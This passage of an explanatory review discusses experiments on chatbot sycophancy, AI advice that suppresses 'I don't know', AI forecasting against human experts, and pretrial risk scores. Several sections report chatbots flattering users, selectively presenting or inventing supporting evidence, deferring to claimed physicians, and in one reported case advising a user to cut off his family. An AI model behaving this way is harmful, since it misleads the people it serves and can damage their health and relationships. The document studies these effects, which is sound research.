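The fivefold difference comes from a comparison that Batista and Griffiths had not listed among their main predictions. The differences they did predict were less clear. People using the unmodified chatbot were less likely to find the rule than people using the contradicting one, but this difference was barely significant (one-sided *p* = 0.043). The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not significant.

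Dropout also differed between the groups, with 16.1% of participants who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Puzzled people may have been more likely to give up, which would make random sequences look more effective than they were. But even if 16% of the random-sequence group had left without a final guess and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot.

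Batista and Griffiths also departed from their registered plan. They recovered partial data from people who did not finish, instead of excluding those people, used a different type of significance test, and had a cheaper LLM mark the answers. These changes are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, but they could affect a result as close to the significance threshold as *p* = 0.043.

The task was low-stakes. Participants took a median of 5.4 minutes, were paid $1.10, and probably had no strong feelings about number sequences. People may hold on to political or medical beliefs more firmly, or a chatbot may be more reluctant to challenge those beliefs.

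### Whether agreeable advice distorts choices

A larger experiment found that ordinary chatbots helped people despite being sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and giving money to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI or after chatting for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

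The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI, which suggests that the chatbot did not push them further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% had predicted that people with opposite leanings would end up further apart.

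On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations and made them more confident. It also made them more confident on tasks that depended on personal preferences, where it is much harder to judge whether the extra confidence was justified.

Sycophancy still did harm. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the chat no longer brought people significantly closer together. The chatbot also gave the right answer less often. But even this version did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI.

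The results of the two experiments probably differ because the chatbots could offer different kinds of help. In the number task, a chatbot helps most by providing a sequence that does not fit the person's guess, which a sycophantic chatbot leaves out. Someone estimating a tax bill needs a calculation, which the chatbot can supply whatever answer she favours. Sycophancy is therefore likely to do the most harm when someone asks a chatbot to find evidence about a theory she already holds.

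Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and this imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024. The chatbot in the experiment was slightly more sycophantic than most, so the experiment's results do not depend on an unusually frank model. But most of the decisions involved a few dollars or were hypothetical.

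In one experiment cited by Batista and Griffiths, short political conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect. In another experiment they cite, people became more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict with someone else. That experiment compared sycophantic AI with AI designed to avoid sycophancy, so it does not show what people would have thought without AI.

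*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that LLMs answering medical questions over several turns were more likely to give in to users who said they were physicians, with odds 2.62 times as high as for lay people. Deferring to a physician is often sensible, but it means the models push back least on the people whose errors can most directly harm patients. The study did not test what physicians then decided.

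The most serious reports concern people who came to believe things that were plainly untrue. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The paper reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. These reports show that the problem deserves attention, but they don't show how often chatbots cause it or what would have happened to the same people without one.

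### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A chatbot can also create false certainty when the user has no opinion for it to agree with. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

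In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
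|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. They must have abandoned some correct answers they would have given alone, as well as guessing at questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. Yet they were more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it among unpaid participants, and 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it among paid participants.

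Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In the two experiments where advice was optional, they asked for it on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions when paid, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 when unpaid. Payment also raised the share of answers they got right with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the two experiments that reminded them of the payment before each question, they declined to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

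In the experiment with optional advice and payment reminders, the payment rules imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents on average, and people without it about 3 cents. The researchers had expected AI to weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined, but found no significant evidence of this. Larger rewards or penalties might have changed behaviour more.

The main limitation is that the AI was wrong by design. People have good reason to answer more questions when they get advice from a usually reliable source. Participants weren't told that this source was unreliable, and their experience of other chatbots may have led them to expect reliable advice. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly except on the hardest one. The experiments therefore show how people react to a fluent wrong answer,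 but they don't measure how much harm a typical chatbot does.

### How often chatbots guess

The harm in ordinary use depends partly on how often chatbots guess instead of declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with a set of hard factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that never declines therefore scores 100%, even if it answers most questions correctly.

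Rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra (51%) guessed less than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (92%).

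A model that answers more questions correctly can still mislead its users more often. The company's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. When Claude gave an answer, it was right about 79% of the time, compared with about 93% for Gemini.

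The second pair of figures matters more for people who rarely decline to answer once they have been given an answer. But a chatbot that declines to answer will only help if its users accept that they don't know either. Researchers could test this by repeating the film experiments with a chatbot that declines some of the questions.

### Remedies

Chandra and colleagues used simulations to examine two obvious remedies, making chatbots truthful and warning users about sycophancy. In their model, a user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, for 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents the evidence that best supports that opinion. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

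This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened about half of the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. A chatbot that could report only true facts misled fewer users, but it still misled some by leaving out facts on the other side. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but had to work out how much, were also harder to mislead. They were most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because extreme sycophancy was easy to spot.

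Warned users were more likely to be misled by a sycophantic chatbot when it was also limited to true statements than when it invented evidence, because selective truths are harder to detect. The simulations assume that people reason perfectly, and nobody tested these warnings on real users.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a more hopeful explanation for their results, which is that people who know how agreeable chatbots usually are can allow for it. In their experiment, the chats narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings more among frequent AI users than among others. The two accounts are compatible, because people may correct for sycophancy well enough on average while a few are still badly misled.

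Instructions to the chatbot itself can reduce sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. A simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The model finished with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% without the instruction. The instruction made little difference on ordinary knowledge questions without such pressure.

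Real users liked this version less. In discussions of three policy questions with 200 people, they rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the unmodified chatbot, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. It did not significantly change the average rise in confidence. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with this version and 3.6% of those with the unmodified chatbot, but the evidence for differences across all the versions was borderline. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the study cannot show whether doubt made anyone more accurate.

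*Why LLMs Give In* tested giving the model the verified answer in advance. Without that answer, the odds of sycophancy were 2.3 times as high in longer conversations and 4.9 times as high in single exchanges. This safeguard could work where a hospital has reliable guidelines to supply, but not where nobody knows the answer.

Batista and Griffiths' results also give ordinary users a reason to take the same precaution as clinicians and ask the chatbot before revealing their own theory. But the experiment took its random sequences from a list prepared in advance, so it does not show that an ordinary chatbot would choose equally useful ones.

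Companies have a commercial reason to be cautious about making chatbots less agreeable, because users in Naveed and Fain's study gave the accurate chatbot lower ratings. But they have little reason to make chatbots more agreeable, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both the accurate chatbot's tone and its disagreement with users, so users may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. An experiment that varied the two separately would show whether a chatbot can contradict people without losing their trust.

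## Executives and forecasters who consult a chatbot

Executives deciding whether to build a factory or buy a rival need forecasts as well as facts, because the right choice depends partly on future demand and prices. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and by then an executive whose chatbot has made her overconfident may already have spent the money.

### The Nvidia experiment

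Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, describes the procedure:

1. Participants looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price, which had risen a lot, and privately forecast the price one month ahead.
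2. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One discussed the forecast with peers in small groups. The other consulted ChatGPT and had instructions not to talk to anyone.
3. Everyone submitted a revised forecast, and the researchers compared both forecasts with the actual price a month later.

| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
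| Forecasts given to a decimal place | More common | Less common |
| Accuracy compared with the first forecast | Worse | Better |

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, because nobody can know next month's share price to the cent. This is an indirect measure. Someone who copies $137.42 from a chatbot's answer may be no more confident than before, and people who have just agreed on a number in a discussion will probably pick a round one. The researchers could have tested calibration directly by asking participants for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price.

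Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past rise, that its detailed and confident answers impressed the executives, and that peers restrained one another because nobody wanted to look naive. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

There is independent evidence that chatbots extend recent trends when they make forecasts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for sets of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank how they would do in the following week. Shares that had recently risen tended to fall back, but the model ranked them highly, so its rankings were worse than chance. In a separate test on 10,000 monthly returns, it forecast an average gain of 2.2%, while the shares gained 1.15%. Chen and colleagues' 2025 revision reports that the tendency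 to extend trends is difficult to eliminate.

However, people who had ranked the same shares made the same mistake. ChatGPT's tendency may explain why its users became more optimistic, but it cannot explain why the people who talked to peers became more cautious.

### What one share price can show

The two groups started with similar forecasts, but their revised averages were about $7.31 apart. The ChatGPT group's average would have been closer to Nvidia's final price if that price had been above the midpoint of the two averages, which was about $1.46 above the average first forecast.

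With 300 participants, the experiment provides good evidence about how ChatGPT and peers changed people's forecasts, but much weaker evidence about which source made the forecasts more accurate. If all the participants forecast the same month, the accuracy result depends on a single outcome. Running the experiment in several months would have added only a few more outcomes.

Predicting a share price is also a poor test of how well someone understands a business. In *Can Executives Predict How Firm News Affects Stock Price?*, more than 650 executives of American public companies predicted how their own company's share price would respond to a quarterly report they had already read. They got the direction wrong a third of the time. If insiders are wrong this often about a single day, an outsider who gets close to Nvidia's price a month ahead may just be lucky.

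The experiment also had no third group of people who reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it couldn't measure the effect of being asked twice, which sometimes leads people to revise a forecast by itself. ChatGPT had no live market data. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four newer systems and still found outdated or invented information and basic financial misconceptions, although the systems could beat the market when people guided and supervised them.

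### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

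Suppose that each of a series of events really has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 80% each time, and an overconfident one says 90%:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better on four questions out of five, but the other forecaster scores better in the long run, so a one-question test would usually rank them in the wrong order.

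If *p* is the true chance of the event and *f* is the forecast, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. The penalty is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. Because the first term depends on the questions, it makes little sense to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions.

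In the example, the penalty is only 0.01 per question, while the gap between the two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.08 across questions. It would take about 250 unrelated questions for the better forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adding forecasters does not solve this problem if they all answer the same few questions.

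### A biased assistant that still helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM could improve people's forecasts on several subjects. In November 2023 the researchers asked 991 people recruited online to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of commercial flights operating on one day, and the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December.

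The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three chatbots. Some got GPT-4 Turbo, told to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Others got the same model, told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got a much weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

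| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

(Schoenegger and colleagues scaled the errors so that the six questions could count equally.)

The careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, which was not a significant difference. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were further from the truth on all six questions. When the researchers asked both assistants to forecast migrant arrivals directly, the careful one's forecast was 20% too high and the overconfident one's was 471% too high.

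A question about Bitcoin's hash rate accounts for part of the result. The hash rate measures the network's computing power and is an enormous number, but many participants may have entered the price of a bitcoin instead. The overconfident assistant led people to give much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the correct one. Without that question, the careful assistant did significantly better than the overconfident one, although Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

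Even then, people with the overconfident assistant beat the control group. Schoenegger and colleagues think discussing numbers with a capable model may have made people deliberate more. A simpler explanation is that few people have any idea how many flights operate in a day, so even a biased estimate can be better than their own guess. On the rouble question, however, users of the overconfident assistant had larger errors than the control group (0.78 against 0.67).

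This may also explain why the Nvidia experiment turned out differently. The executives had just seen a chart of the price and already knew roughly what the answer would be, so ChatGPT could add little except a prediction of the price's direction, which was probably too optimistic. Access to current data cannot explain the difference, because neither GPT-4 Turbo in this study nor ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment had it.

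The study is stronger than the Nvidia experiment, but it used only six questions and had no group working without a chatbot. The control group used a weaker model, which could conceivably have made their forecasts worse, although Schoenegger and colleagues think that unlikely.

They also looked at each group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most individual forecasts because people's errors partly cancel out. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant had made individuals more accurate on average but the crowd less accurate, since errors that everyone takes from the same source do not cancel. (With all six questions, its crowd did best, so the evidence is mixed.)

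That possibility matters for Parra-Moyano and colleagues' advice to combine AI with peer discussion. Çelebi describes a version in which a team asks an AI for a first assessment and then meets to debate it. The members would stay more independent if they wrote down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's.

### AI forecasters against experts

AI forecasting has improved substantially since these experiments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a 2023 tournament in which GPT-4 did not significantly outperform forecasting 50% on every question. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers.

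The most direct evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives its professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
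|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The choice of system also matters, because a team of all 274 AI entrants scored −12.1.

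ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, shows a similar trend. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives October 2025 Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

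An earlier paper, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), described a system that matched superforecasters, but the questions had already been resolved, so its searches could have turned up information about the outcomes. The developers also tested the system live against market prices on 64 questions, which they acknowledged was too few to show which was more accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but two of its objections deserve an answer:

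- **Old human scores.** The superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results do not have this weakness, because the professionals there answered the same live questions as the AI.
- **Copying.** Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a system can match the human crowd simply by looking up its forecast.

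The second objection applies to people too. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that as of August 2026 no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price once the analysis allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Good Judgment replies that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions, but the central bank schedules only eight of those a year.

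A chatbot can copy market forecasts without harm when an executive asks where interest rates are heading, but copying becomes a problem when she asks whether her largest customer will renew its contract, because there is no market forecast to copy.

Executives tend to ask conditional questions, such as what will happen to sales if they raise prices. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) believes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These are hard to score because a company that leaves its prices alone never learns what a rise would have done. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, adds that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, information that a single probability does not provide.

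Alexander estimates that the general chatbots an executive might consult, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are about six months behind the specialised systems at the top of these rankings. These contests also test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the AI is the stronger partner, people who use its advice usually do worse than the AI would by itself.

### Judging business plans and new ventures

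Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied whole strategies rather than single forecasts. With a start-up accelerator, they compared business plans generated by an LLM with plans by entrepreneurs seeking investment. In a second study, they used a start-up competition to compare an LLM's evaluations of business plans with those of investors. They conclude that the LLM could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as the entrepreneurs and investors.

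Neither comparison measured how well anyone understood the market. A plan can impress its readers and still be wrong about what customers want. An LLM that agrees with investors about a plan also shares their mistakes, and investors often back companies that fail. The LLM worked alone in both studies, so neither shows what happens when an entrepreneur takes its advice.

Csaszar and colleagues also showed how an executive might use an LLM to challenge her thinking. When they described a business school's plan to spend a billion-dollar gift on becoming a centre for technology and entrepreneurship, GPT-4 produced 15 objections, including that courses built around current technology would soon be out of date. They argue that an LLM suits this role because, unlike a junior employee, it isn't afraid to contradict the chief executive. That holds when she asks for objections, but sycophancy may keep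 a chatbot from criticising her plan when she only asks for its opinion.

They also acknowledge that LLMs learn from past data and may therefore reproduce conventional strategies. This would matter even if the advice were accurate, because a company gains little from spotting an opportunity if its rivals learn of it from the same model.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) later compared assessments with real outcomes in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked people and LLMs to assess 30 American technology ventures that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the results.

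The human evaluators' rankings correlated with the actual results at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Several LLMs exceeded 0.60. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put nearly four in five pairs of ventures in the right order. Neither crowds nor teams of people and AI did better than Gemini.

This comes closer to measuring perceptual accuracy, since it compares beliefs about ventures with what happened to them. But the best model's score of 0.74 probably overstates its accuracy. With only 30 ventures, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the top scorer among several models is likely to have had some luck. Kickstarter backers also decide largely from the project's public page, which an LLM can read in full, whereas an investor in a private company has to judge things nobody has written down, such as whether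 the founders will stay together.

### AI advice in working businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. They then tracked the owners' revenue and profits.

The AI adviser made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Judging by their messages to the adviser, the struggling owners may have done worse because they asked about harder problems, but the researchers did not control what anyone asked.

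The experiment measured results but not owners' understanding, so it cannot show how the harm arose. If an owner cut her prices on the adviser's suggestion and lost money, her accounts would not show whether she had come to believe, wrongly, that many more customers would buy, or had judged demand correctly and taken a risk that did not pay off.

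## Risk scores in court

A business owner can at least see the results of her decision in her accounts, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial, often within minutes. Many courts give them a pretrial risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before his case ends. The score is meant to improve the judge's perception of the risk, but she still uses her own judgement to decide whether to release him.

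Most of these scores come from software far simpler than a chatbot. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for nine factors, such as the defendant's age and past convictions, and doesn't use race or gender. Its developers derived the points from 750,000 past records, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The PSA rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violence.

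The scores are better than chance but not precise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. If one defendant went on to get into trouble and another did not, the tools would rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails the other 20. Of those released, 16 get into trouble, so she was right about 64. She was right to jail only those who would have got into trouble if released. Her accuracy is therefore between 64%, if none of the 20 would have, and 84%, if all of them would have. We cannot tell from court records where it falls in that range.

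Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects the score, because when a judge jails someone, nobody can check whether a recommendation to release them was right.

A judge sees things that a defendant's record leaves out, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If she uses them well, the people she jails are riskier than the people she releases with similar records. The shortcut of assuming that the jailed people would have behaved like the released ones therefore makes her seem less accurate than she is.

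Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose researchers show a judge the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withhold it in another 1,000. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If she releases 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, the score has prevented 20 unnecessary stays in jail. The researchers don't need to know how many such people there were, because the number is about the same in both groups and cancels out. They can directly count the other kind of error, which is releasing someone who then gets into trouble. The experiment therefore shows whether the score made the judge more accurate, but not how accurate she is.

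### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues) applied this method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the person with nothing to pay or demands cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them.

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of them. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released without payment, or released someone without payment who was then arrested again.

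| Comparison | Unnecessary bail | Release followed by a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the score, against judge alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Score alone, against judge alone | More | No significant difference |
| Llama 3 alone, against judge alone | More | No significant difference |

The second and third rows are less certain than the first. The software never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. Llama 3, an older LLM, had only the facts that go into the PSA.

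They conclude that the algorithms were less accurate than the judge, but this depends partly on how one weighs the two errors. The judge was clearly better than the PSA only if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to demand it when it was needed. Below that ratio, the data did not clearly favour either. For non-white arrestees, the PSA alone would have made significantly more errors in total than the judge.

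The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It found that the scores changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% were released without payment when the court did not have the score and 45% when it did. Yet new criminal activity occurred in 27% of all cases without the score and 28% with it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

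Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. (This comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout, so it has a missing-outcome problem of its own.)

The other explanation is that bail had little effect. By their estimate, the choice of bail changed whether someone got into trouble in only about 5% of cases. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have done little to reduce crime or missed hearings, although they could still have spared harmless people from paying. This estimate also weakens the measure of accuracy in the earlier analysis, which counts bail as correct for anyone who would have faced a new arrest without it, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest.

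The same judge also handled cases with and without the score, and might have carried over what she learned from one group to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the Dane County trial to examine how an experiment's design can alter a judge's response to a score. The score's effect might therefore differ in a court that supplied it in every case.

### When judges overrule the score

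*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a large study of bail decisions in a major mid-Atlantic city, found that most judges would do better to follow the risk score. All the judges there saw the score, and they often overruled it.

The researchers handled the missing outcomes differently. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The most lenient judges released a wide range of defendants, so the researchers extrapolated from how those defendants behaved to people whom stricter judges had jailed. They then estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, while releasing as many people as the judges did.

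Overruling the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The successful judges seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

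This study and the Dane County study measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so the algorithm could do better only by making better choices about whom to release. In Dane County, the PSA did worse mainly because it recommended bail too often. A score can rank people well even if the recommendation attached to it is too harsh. The Dane County score may also simply have been worse. Because every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the score, that study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

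### Measuring estimates and decisions separately

None of these studies recorded how risky the judge thought each defendant was. A judge who jails more people when shown risk scores may see the defendants as more dangerous, or she may be less willing to accept the same level of risk.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They recruited 2,140 lay people online. About half considered criminal defendants, and the rest considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. The defendants' profiles came from records of people whom courts had released, so their outcomes were known.

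In each setting, some participants saw a risk score between 0% and 100%, with no recommendation, and others saw no score. Within each group, a quarter of participants estimated each person's risk and the rest made the decision. Green and Chen used different people for the two tasks because asking someone to estimate risk would itself make them think about it. They took the average estimate for each defendant as the risk the decision-makers perceived.

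The score raised the accuracy of estimates from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the scale is one minus the Brier score, as its description suggests, someone who answered 50% for every defendant would also have scored 0.75.

The score also changed what people did at a given level of perceived risk. These figures follow from the published model:

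| Perceived risk | Defendant jailed, no score | Defendant jailed, with score | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% | 37% | 62% |

The risk score made participants more lenient towards defendants they thought fairly safe and harsher towards those they thought risky. It made them harsher towards loan applicants, whether they thought the applicants fairly safe or risky.

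The same model gives the level of risk at which a participant was equally likely to say yes or no. For defendants, this level fell only from about 46% to 45%, so participants applied much the same standard more consistently. For loans, it fell from about 69% to 52%, so the standard itself changed.

Green and Chen used simulations to separate the two effects. For loans, better estimates alone would have cut refusals from 22.2% to 14.9%, because most applicants were safer than people had thought. Greater caution raised refusals to 23.2% and cancelled the gain in accuracy. For defendants, better estimates alone would have changed almost nothing. The change in how people weighed risk reduced unnecessary detention and raised the accuracy of decisions slightly, from 57.7% to 60.4%. Green and Chen write in their summary that such shifts counteracted the benefits of better prediction, but this describes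 the loan results much better than the results for defendants.

Participants who saw the score gave risk more weight in their decisions, but they did not seem to notice the change. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

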